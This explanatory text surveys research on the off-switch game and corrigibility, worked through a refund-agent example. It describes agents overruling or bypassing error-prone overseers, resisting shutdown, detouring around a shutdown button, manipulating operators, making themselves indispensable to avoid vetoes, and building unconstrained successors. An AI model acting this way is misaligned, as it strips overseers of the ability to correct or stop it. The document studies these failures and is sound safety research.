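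Milli and colleagues measure obedience, which is the probability that the robot does what the human orders. They also measure the autonomy advantage, which is the payoff the robot can expect from its own choice minus the payoff from following the order. (They write this as Δ, the same symbol used for the deferral incentive, but here it measures the value of overriding the human.) A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of 0, so it can never do better than the human's own decisions.

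A robot can improve on a person's orders, even though she is the only one who knows the weights, because her mistakes vary from one order to the next while her preferences stay the same. Suppose a manager has approved refunds for lost parcels forty times and then turns one down late on a Friday. An agent that has seen the forty approvals has good evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot, which averages over everything it believes about the weights, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. They also proved that blind obedience is optimal if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best choice under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she does err, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise her bad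 orders, and then obeys only the good ones. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot eventually gains over a blindly obedient one, but the longer it takes to learn the weights, because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants.

The simulations had 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2, with the weights and features drawn at random from bell curves. The robot used a method that needs less computation than the ideal one. It acted on the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the past orders most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

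A designer might worry about such a robot's first few rounds, when it has little information. Here the maximum likelihood robot has an advantage over the ideal one. It follows the first order unless no possible weights could make that order the best choice, and no other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to the first order. A robot that starts with assumptions about the weights, as the ideal one does, may overrule the human's first order.

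### When the robot's picture of the human is wrong

These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human, but Milli and colleagues think it "almost certain" that a real robot's model will be wrong. They examined three ways it could be wrong.

The robot may misjudge β, which describes how error-prone the human is. This doesn't affect the maximum likelihood robot's choices, because a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. It does affect the ideal robot, which uses β to decide how much an order should change its prior beliefs.

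The robot's model may also include features the human doesn't care about. In the simulations, this made the robot more obedient than the right model would have, and it still ended up with the largest possible autonomy advantage. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so it less readily treats one as a mistake.

The dangerous case is a model that leaves out features the human cares about. The robot is then less obedient than it should be, and its autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret", in the paper's phrase, meaning that the advantage turns negative and the robot would do better to obey blindly. For example, the manager might refuse refunds to customers under investigation for fraud, while the agent's model includes only the amount and the length of the delay. Her refusals look random to the agent, so it treats them as careless mistakes and pays the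 refunds, overruling her in the very cases where she has information it lacks.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed based on that order alone. With the right model, it nearly always should have, since some set of weights will nearly always justify a single order. If it often would not have obeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

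Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure they "err on the side of obedience". The case for this recommendation is stronger than the simulations alone would suggest. The simulated human's mistakes were independent of each other, so they averaged out. A real manager may have a bias, such as always underestimating how many claims are fraudulent, which would affect every order in the same direction. The robot would then learn the bias as if it were a preference. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational. The advantage of autonomy over obedience is therefore probably smaller with real people than with simulated ones.

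### A human who cannot compare the options

Some apparent mistakes are not mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the robot a more realistic way of forming its beliefs. In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other player must act on that message. Here the message is a list of the human's past choices. Somebody making risotto, for example, prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 7 to 5. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and comes up with a new recipe. It can use that recipe, keep the best one she already knows, or ask her. She is boundedly rational, meaning that she judges each recipe with some random error, so her choice between two nearly equal recipes is close to a toss-up.

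Benavoli and colleagues confirmed the main results of the off-switch paper in this setting, including that a robot certain of a human's tastes does best not to ask her if she makes mistakes. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should ask depends on the numbers, as in the refund example. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot had seen 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, as the theory requires. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and which of three approximate methods they used made little difference.

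They therefore argue against building such agents on neural networks that give no measure of uncertainty. The result rules out an agent that acts on its best guess as though it were certain, but not neural networks in general, since a network can be trained to output probabilities.

They then consider a human who says when two options seem equally good to her, instead of guessing. A robot that is certain of her tastes now has a reason to bypass her only when the options are nearly tied, because asking her does no harm when one is clearly better. So it is easier to defer to an overseer who admits she can't tell than to an equally limited one who always answers.

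Difficulty can arise from conflicting aims as well as from ties, as a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), shows. Suppose a customer of ten years returns a faulty lamp two days after the deadline. Giving a refund breaks the shop's policy, but refusing may lose the customer. If the manager has to say yes or no, she may put the policy first on Monday and the customer first on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot cannot distinguish a fully rational person who chooses this way from a boundedly rational one. If the robot is also certain of what she wants, it will avoid her supervision, even though she has made no mistake.

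Their remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options, and to have the robot keep a separate estimate for each of the person's aims. If the human is rational, asking is then never "dominated", meaning that no other move is better. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because when the aims conflict, the theory often can't rank the moves at all. Still, Benavoli and colleagues make a good practical point about how companies collect preferences to train language models. People usually have to pick the better of two answers, which, they object, makes considered judgements look like noise.

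### Should an agent ignore an unreliable human?

All of these models imply, uncomfortably, that the less reliable the human is, the more reason the agent has to ignore her. In some cases anyone would want this, because an agent that yielded to everybody would also be dangerous. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should give way to its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

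The implication is more troubling for competent adults. An agent might use their mistakes as a reason to stop consulting them, and it might not do so openly. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled. Such an agent has an incentive to make a veto less likely, and Clark argues that it could do so without disabling anything, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people who hold the veto.

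One reply is that an agent is justified in bypassing a human only if the human is quite unreliable, or unreliable in a particular way. An agent that is 70% sure of its refund list should still ask a manager who is wrong 40% of the time. If her only fault is that she misses errors, the agent never gains by bypassing her.

Another reply is that the off-switch game lets the agent ask only one person. A real agent could often ask somebody else, explain its proposal more clearly, or wait until the manager is less busy. The toddler's car could offer the off switch to a parent over the phone. Where such options exist, an unreliable overseer is a reason to find better oversight, and it is a mistake to compare this overseer only with having none.

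The formulas use the manager's error rate, but the agent has only an estimate of it, and underestimating the manager can lose more than overestimating her. Suppose the agent thinks the manager is no better than a coin toss, when in fact she errs 10% of the time. It pays without asking, for an expected value of 1, when asking would have been worth 5.7, so it loses 4.7. If the agent instead asks a manager who is no better than a coin toss because it thinks she is good, it gets 0.5 instead of 1 and loses only 0.5. In this example, an agent that is unsure how reliable the manager is should lean towards asking.

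The same argument is less decisive when the agent is very confident. At 99%, asking a manager who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.89 and paying at once is worth 9.7, so asking loses 0.81 if the agent's confidence is justified. But if the true probability is 70%, paying without asking is worth 4.7 less than asking, a loss nearly six times as large. The agent would be better off bypassing this manager only if it were at least 85% sure that the right figure is 99% and not 70%.

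## What happens when the agent is wrong about people, or stops being uncertain?

The refund agent has been overconfident at times, but it has always allowed that the list might be wrong. An agent that is certain the list is right is much harder to correct, because nothing the manager does can change its mind. An agent could be this certain because of a programming mistake, or because it has studied people until it sees nothing more to learn.

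### A plus sign instead of a minus sign

The proof that an uncertain agent defers to a rational human assumes that the agent has the right model of what she might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer made a mistake in that model.

In Carey's simplest game, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. She tells the robot which action to take, and the robot treats her order as evidence about θ before it decides. There is a one in ten chance that a sign error in the robot's program makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead.

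The faulty robot starts out just as unsure about θ as the working one. But it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. If the human orders the safe action, the robot takes her order for a slip and ignores it. Even if she always gives the right order, the game is worth

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

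to her on average. The first two terms come from working robots and the last two from faulty ones. Carey chose the error rate of one in ten for illustration. With these payoffs, the human comes out ahead only if fewer than about 6% of robots have the error.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, once the robot has started the risky action. The faulty robot disobeys because it expects at least 2 from continuing, so the 5% chance of losing 50 remains.

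Next, Carey hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, whatever it expects to gain by continuing. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The problem returns if the robot can avoid the state in which the button works. Carey considers four versions of this game, which differ in how much the programmers reward the robot for shutting down and how much reward it loses by avoiding that state.

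| Robot's reward for shutting down | Detour around the button | What the faulty robot does | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Available | Takes the detour | Loses 50 in 5% of cases |
| Large | Available | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| As much as it expected from carrying on | Costs the robot a little | Lets her shut it down | 0.9 |
| As much as it expected from carrying on | Earns the robot a little | Takes the detour | Loses 50 in 5% of cases |

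The last two rows use utility indifference, an idea meant to make the robot neither seek nor avoid shutdown. But if the robot can use the button's parts for something else, even a trivial gain is enough to make it take the detour.

Any design fails if somebody programs it wrongly, as a defender of assistance games could point out, but people want a shutdown button for the cases in which something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that the button should work even if part of the model is wrong, and would prefer a small, separately verified module that can force a shutdown. According to Carey, a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate (how much less the robot values later rewards) can cause trouble similar to the sign error.

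### An agent that rules out a bad list

The refund agent has the same problem if its model assigns zero probability to the list being wrong. It then values paying at 10. If the manager errs at a rate e, the agent values asking her at 10(1 − e), because it assumes she can only change the outcome by blocking a good payment. Δ is therefore −10e, so any error rate above zero makes the agent prefer to act without asking.

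The agent's experience with the manager makes matters worse. Suppose that three lists in ten are wrong and that she never makes a mistake. She refuses 30% of the lists, and the agent, which believes that every list is right, concludes that she errs 30% of the time. It values asking her at 10 × 0.7 = 7, which is correct, but it values paying without asking at 10, when the true value is 1.

An agent with a misspecified model, meaning one whose assumptions leave out the truth, can't recover by collecting more data. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it fits the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. By contrast, an agent that is 99% sure of its list can recover quickly. If three managers who each err independently 10% of the time refuse the list, the agent's confidence falls to 92%, then 55%, then 12%. Paying is worthwhile only when confidence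 is above two thirds, so after the second refusal the agent would no longer pay even if it could.

### Fully updated deference

An agent may stop deferring to humans once it has learned enough, even if its program has no bugs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this problem on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. His article, *Problem of fully updated deference*, begins with an AI system that gives equal probability to three utility functions and believes that its programmers know which is right. The system starts working on the first and sees the programmers move towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first was wrong and now gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

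Suppose pursuing the right goal is worth 10 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, so a guess is worth 5. A compromise between the two goals is worth 4. The programmers are less capable than the system, but they know the goal and would achieve 6 on their own after a shutdown. Shutting down is therefore the system's best option.

Yudkowsky objects that the system could instead avoid the shutdown, watch the programmers until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. In the example, this option is worth 10. A system that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves this option out because its agent considers a single action and has no later chance to learn.

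A designer can't keep the system deferring by making it believe that no observation will settle which goal is right. The system defers only because it thinks the programmers' actions depend on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If they don't, the programmers' wish to shut the system down is no evidence about the goal, and the system has no reason to comply. Any uncertainty it can't resolve has no further effect on whether it defers, because it averages over the remaining possible goals and acts on the average as if that were its goal.

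### Does a correct agent need to defer?

The natural reply is that an agent that has learned what people want doesn't need to defer to them. In the example, the programmers are better off with 10 than with 6. If the agent resists shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake by the humans' own standards, they seem to lose nothing.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this point between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) developed assistance games. Russell objects that Yudkowsky's argument needs an agent certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better goal. An agent with a broad prior would learn gradually, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it was still unsure. It would also have to ask before staying switched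 on to observe, unless it knew that observing was harmless.

Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops learning once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict when this will happen. He thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write would by then have settled on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an agent that people could safely leave in charge, but even that agent would not let them edit the rule.

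They also disagree about small errors. Russell says that if the agent's final goal is only 0.1% different from the true one, people still get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This follows if the 0.1% measures the value lost when the agent pursues its goal, but not if it measures how often the agent and the human disagree. A refund agent can agree with its manager about 999 customers in 1,000 and still ruin the shop by approving an enormous fraudulent claim from the other one.

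Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If it could, Russell's reply is less reassuring, because the people in charge can't easily tell a correctly updated agent from a wrongly updated one. Suppose one refund agent overrules the manager because it has correctly learned that she makes mistakes on Friday afternoons, and another overrules her because its model has no concept of fraud (the kind of missing feature that Milli and colleagues studied). Each agent pays the refund and, if she asks, tells her that her refusal was a mistake. She might find out which agent was right, but only after the refund has been paid.

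So the agent may have no uncertainty left while its designers still don't know whether it learned the right thing, which is why they want a switch. Yudkowsky thinks an agent would need to share this doubt. It would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will come out wrong, even after taking that belief into account. He compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some unusual decision theories can represent the man's predicament, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of them produces an agent that accepts correction.

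### Neth's two objections

Neth argues that even an uncertain agent with no fault in its program might not defer. The example is again Rob, the assistant that may book Alice an expensive hotel.

The first objection is that Rob might not value learning what Alice thinks. The theorem that free information never hurts does not hold in every decision theory. Some theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and Neth thinks designers might have good reasons to build agents that follow them, since many people care about risk in this way. Such an agent may turn down information because it could be misleading.

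Refunds show how this can happen. In one such theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, scaled down according to how likely it is. Suppose the agent squares these probabilities, so that a 70% chance counts as 49%. A manager who errs 30% of the time is worth asking by ordinary expected value, since 7 − 13 × 0.3 = 3.1. For the risk-averse agent, asking her is worth

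−20 + 0.91² × 20 + 0.49² × 10 ≈ −1.0,

where 0.91 is the chance of avoiding the loss of 20 and 0.49 is the chance of gaining 10. Paying at once is worth −5.3, so the agent does nothing. It has failed to defer, but in this case the failure is harmless.

Rob may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth points out that if there is even a tiny chance of an incorrect update, Rob should refuse free information in at least one situation.

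This first objection depends on whether Alice's answer takes effect automatically or Rob hears it and then decides, a difference Neth acknowledges is important. If Alice never errs and her answer takes effect automatically, asking always does at least as well as any other choice, so even a very risk-averse agent loses nothing by asking.

Neth's second objection is that Rob may not expect to learn Alice's actual preferences, for example because the channel is noisy or because she might lie or deceive herself. Asking stops being worthwhile once about 1.2% of her answers mislead Rob. If 2% do, deferring is worth 39.7, while booking at once is worth 40. If Rob could hear her answer and still choose, listening would be worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. After a "no", Rob would be 84% sure that she didn't want the hotel, but it would still book, because the booking is worth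 45 on average if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't.

Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning looks fine if its prior is reasonable. But assistance games were supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, and specifying the right prior over what people want is presumably just as hard. Neth also imagines a case with higher stakes, where Rob is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and carries it out without asking.

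No one knows how often real agents would fail to defer for these reasons. Neth thinks that misleading signals are common enough to make the risk substantial, and that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic. But Neth admits that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. This weakens the objections as predictions about those models, and weakens the original guarantee just as much.

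### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

Designers can give the agent more hypotheses, so that the truth is more likely to be among them. In Carey's game, the robot would only have needed to consider both signs, but a programmer who thought of that would have corrected the sign instead. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add that even a complex model may leave something out, and that a robot that keeps revising its hypotheses may fit them too closely to the latest data. Carey notes that reasoning about every possible world and value function is intractable. Designers would have to approximate, and the approximations could contain new errors.

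Bobu and colleagues would rather have the robot notice when none of its hypotheses about what a person wants fits. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's model of her preferences doesn't include distance from the table. As the robot estimates what she wants, it also estimates how well her actions fit each hypothesis. If none fits well, it infers that it doesn't understand her. They tested this on an arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

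The method's weakness is that a missing hypothesis can look like human carelessness. The robot should trust its own judgement more if the person is careless and less if its model is incomplete. Adding hypotheses makes these two problems harder to tell apart, since a rich model can explain almost any single push. The robot may then need a lot of human input before it finds that no hypothesis explains all of it. Bobu and colleagues tested only motion-planning tasks with a few features.

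In Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model would have led it to do the same. This test can fail in another way. Carey describes a robot whose program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action and always carries out the bad one. When the human repeatedly chooses the good action, the robot seems to predict her perfectly, so it passes the test. It then takes the bad action for ever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

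Another repair is to keep several models of the human and weight them by probability. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example where this fails to protect the operator. She wants one of three actions and reports which, but the agent can manipulate her first. Under one model, manipulation shifts her report by one place, and under the other it has no effect. If the agent puts enough weight on the first model, it expects to do best by manipulating her and correcting for the shift. If manipulation actually has no effect, the correction leads the agent to the wrong action, and the result is worth −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing as she says would have been worth 2/3 under either model.

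*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a repair that combines a very broad prior with pessimism. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a huge negative reward, −L, is possible. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, so it can never rule out that something new will cause the loss. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a human. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of losing 999 at every step from then on is enough to trigger the handover. An agent that had paid thousands of ordinary refunds would hand over control when it met something sufficiently unlike them, without needing to know whether the manager would object.

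Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, while calling on mentors less and less often. They also proved that, if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently short program can recognise. The L that guarantees this doubles with each extra bit of program length.

No computer can run this agent exactly, and the proofs don't yet cover a practical approximation. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't achieve anything recognisably new unless a mentor does so first. The guarantee also holds only if the mentors never cause the disaster. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

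## What changes when asking costs something, the work continues, or other agents are involved?

In the off-switch game, asking takes no time or effort, the agent considers only one action, and no other agents are involved. A real refund agent interrupts a busy manager when it asks, draws up another list the next day, and may work alongside agents that handle vouchers or advertising. Each of these differences can change whether it should ask.

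### The price of a question

Let c be the asking cost, meaning the value of the time and attention that a question and its review take up. The agent shares the overseer's payoff, so her lost time is also a loss to the agent. Asking is then worth E[π(U) · U] − c, while acting and doing nothing are worth what they were before. The agent should ask when

E[π(U) · U] − c > max(E[U], 0), or equivalently Δ > c.

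In other words, it should ask when the expected improvement exceeds the cost.

In the refund example, Δ is 6 if the manager never errs, so asking her is worthwhile at any cost below 6. If she errs 20% of the time, asking is worth 7 − 13 × 0.2 = 4.4 before costs. Paying the refund at once is worth 1, so the limit falls to 4.4 − 1 = 3.4. If an hour of her time is worth 3 to the shop, the agent could justify taking nearly two hours if she never errs, but little more than one if she errs 20% of the time.

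*Value of Information* (2026) takes the idea for this rule from a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. It applies the rule to language models, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do with REVOIR.

An agent that was 99% sure of its list still did better by showing it to a manager who never made mistakes, as long as asking had no downside. Once asking has a downside, it is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence falls within a certain range.

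| Asking cost | Ask a faultless manager if confidence is between | Ask a manager who errs 20% of the time if it is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.33 and 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.10 and 0.95 | 0.42 and 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.30 and 0.85 | 0.58 and 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.60 and 0.70 | never |

These ranges hold only for these stakes. An agent that is 99.9% sure of an ordinary list has a Δ of 0.02 and should not bother a busy manager. If a wrong list would lose 5,000 instead of 20, Δ rises to 5 at the same confidence. If a designer sets one confidence threshold for all tasks, the agent will ask too often about small matters and too rarely about large ones.

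An agent that is certain what the action is worth has a Δ of 0 at best, so any cost of asking gives it a reason to bypass the overseer. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a communication cost to their version of the off-switch game.

Counting only the minutes a question takes underestimates c when other questions compete for the person's attention. If the manager can answer only one question this morning and another agent has a question worth 6, then using her time on a question worth 2 means the shop loses the 6, however short the question is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this competition for attention. In its model, an agent can also search for the missing fact itself, which takes the agent's time but leaves the person free to help with other tasks. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should give up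 and ask. It can do other work while it waits for the answer.

An answer can be valuable even if it teaches the agent nothing about the action, because it can give the agent permission. An agent may know that a payment is correct and still need the manager's consent to send it. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question cannot be worth asking for its information if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. In that paper's model, only a verified act of consent or withdrawal changes the agent's authority, so greater confidence does not give the agent permission.

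The rule also undervalues questions whose answers the agent can use again. Suppose the refund agent is unsure whether its method of finding the affected customers works, and it will use that method for ten batches without learning the results. Asking a manager who is never wrong about the method once is worth 10 × 7 = 70, while paying all ten batches without asking is worth 10, so the question is worth 60 instead of the 6 it would be worth for a single batch. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies a similar repeated problem. For each user query, an agent either guesses the right label or gets it from an expert at a fixed cost, and it uses the expert's answers to label later queries. An agent that can reuse answers in this way should ask more at the start than the one-off rule recommends.

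### A hundred rounds instead of one

Further rounds can also give an agent a reason to stay on when its overseer tells it to switch off. Suppose a game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, a (worth −1 each time) and b (worth +1), and the agent knows neither value. In each round, the agent can propose an action, carry one out without asking, do nothing, or switch itself off for good. The overseer can answer a proposal only with "go ahead" or "switch off", and the agent can disobey.

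In round 1 the agent proposes a, and she tells it to switch off. It correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. If the game ended there, it would have no reason to stay on. But with 99 rounds left, it can do nothing for now and propose b in round 2. If she approves, doing b in every remaining round yields 99, while switching off yields 0. So the agent has a reason to disobey, even though she made no mistake and it understood her.

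The problem is that the overseer has only one reply for two messages, "not that" and "stop altogether". Suppose she can also say "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent on. A rational overseer who knows that b is good will say "wait" when the agent proposes a. If she says "switch off" instead, the agent can infer that nothing else it might do is worthwhile, so it gains nothing by staying on.

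This repair works only if she knows what else the agent could do. An overseer who has never heard of b might say "switch off" in good faith, and an agent that suspects this again has its earlier reason to stay on. Yudkowsky's objection about fully updated deference also applies, since an agent with many rounds ahead of it can benefit from staying on just to watch.

Long tasks also make the overseer's judgement less reliable. She may be able to judge one refund quite well, but a hundred-step plan is much harder to evaluate when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. An agent that knows she sometimes rejects good plans has more reason to overrule her. The designer can have her approve the plan in small steps, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the task.

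Suppose the manager can check the whole refund list at a cost of 1, with an error rate of 20%, or check every customer separately at a total cost of 5, with no errors. The quick check is worth 4.4 − 1 = 3.4 and the thorough one 7 − 5 = 2, so the quick check is better even though it lets some wrong lists through. At an error rate of 40%, the quick check is worth only 0.8, less than the 1 from paying without asking, and the thorough check is best because it is still worth 2.

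### Is it enough to ask only when unsure?

In the off-switch game, a corrigible agent is one that always prefers to wait for the overseer. Over a long task, such an agent would have to offer the overseer a veto before every step, even trivial ones. Many people would prefer an agent that asks when it is really uncertain, acts when it is not, and still stops when told to. That agent isn't corrigible under this definition, because it sometimes acts before anyone can object.

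There is a good case for the looser standard if the agent is calibrated. The agent in the 100-round game disobeys an order, but instead of carrying out the action the human rejected, it does nothing for a round and then makes a different proposal. Corrigibility may therefore be better treated as a matter of degree, and it is worth finding out how much harm an agent can do when it is slightly less than fully corrigible.

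However, that agent's failures do little harm because it has the right model of its overseer. Carey's robot with the sign error received the order to stop and continued with the harmful action. When an agent skips needless questions, people lose some control over small matters, but they can correct the agent later if it obeys orders to stop. If it treats those orders as optional too, they may not be able to correct it. So the looser standard is much easier to defend for asking than for obeying a shutdown order.

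### Learning from a mentor

The calculations above require a rough estimate of how likely an action is to go wrong, which a new agent may not have. Most learning algorithms get this estimate by trying every kind of action, which is fine if the agent can make up for its mistakes later. A surgical robot can't learn which cuts are fatal this way, but it could ask someone who knows.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, by asking a mentor. At each step the agent sees a new case and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken. The aim is that, as T grows, the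 agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe becomes as good as the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

In general it can't achieve both. Plaut and colleagues proved this even under the assumption that what the mentor did in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. They divide the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others, so an agent that asks rarely can only guess in most of them.

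A single wrong guess carries little risk, because the sections are small and the danger can't rise steeply within one. But the risk adds up over many wrong guesses. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. With typical values for the other numbers, each mistake carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. The agent asks nothing about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those, making about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

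The agent can achieve both aims if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules that approve refunds below some amount has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a larger refund and refuses a smaller one. In the impossibility proof, by contrast, every section can have either answer, so the VC dimension is the number of sections, which grows with T.

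A finite VC dimension is enough if there is some randomness in which cases come up. If an adversary can choose each case exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The rule about refund amounts fails this condition because an adversary can always pick an amount between the largest the manager is known to approve and the smallest she is known to refuse.

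To achieve both aims, the agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have. At random moments, it asks her what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her answer. The rest of the time, it picks a policy according to the weights, but asks before acting if she hasn't taken the same action in a similar enough case. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the check for similar cases limits the harm from any one mistake.

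This algorithm avoids one difficulty with assistance games, because the designer doesn't need to specify a prior over everything people might want. Instead, the agent needs a class of policies that includes the mentor's and must be able to recognise an unfamiliar case.

### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't tell them apart, but a mentor can show it which one to take.

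Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is stricter than the standard in some earlier theories, which depends only on how well the agent does in the situations it reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there is better than any other. They proved that, under the stricter comparison, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of questions both fall to zero.

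How fast they fall depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. After T steps, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, it reaches 1% after 10⁸ steps when n is 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect that data collected before the agent starts work could help a great deal.

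The agent must also measure the similarity between cases perfectly, which nobody knows how to do in general. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. The refund agent could make the same mistake with payments of £99 and £101 if different rules apply above £100.

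All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that has learned from a careless mentor will be about as careless as she is, and it will have stopped asking. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask but can do nothing, which always yields 0. Acting yields at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the agent has a policy that works in familiar cases and that results change gradually as cases become less familiar. If cases are sometimes extremely unfamiliar, an agent that always acts on its first case can have an infinite expected loss. If every case is very unfamiliar, no strategy is guaranteed to do well, since the agent can't explore safely and would miss any gains by never acting.

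Between these extremes, an agent can succeed by acting only in cases close to those it knows, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. But when it does nothing, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, as it could by asking a mentor. The approach also works only if doing nothing is safe. A refund can usually wait a day, but a surgical robot can't simply stop halfway through an operation.

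### An agent that plans for the worst

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is more cautious about its own model of the world. It considers a huge set of possible worlds and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across those worlds.

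To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one possible world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

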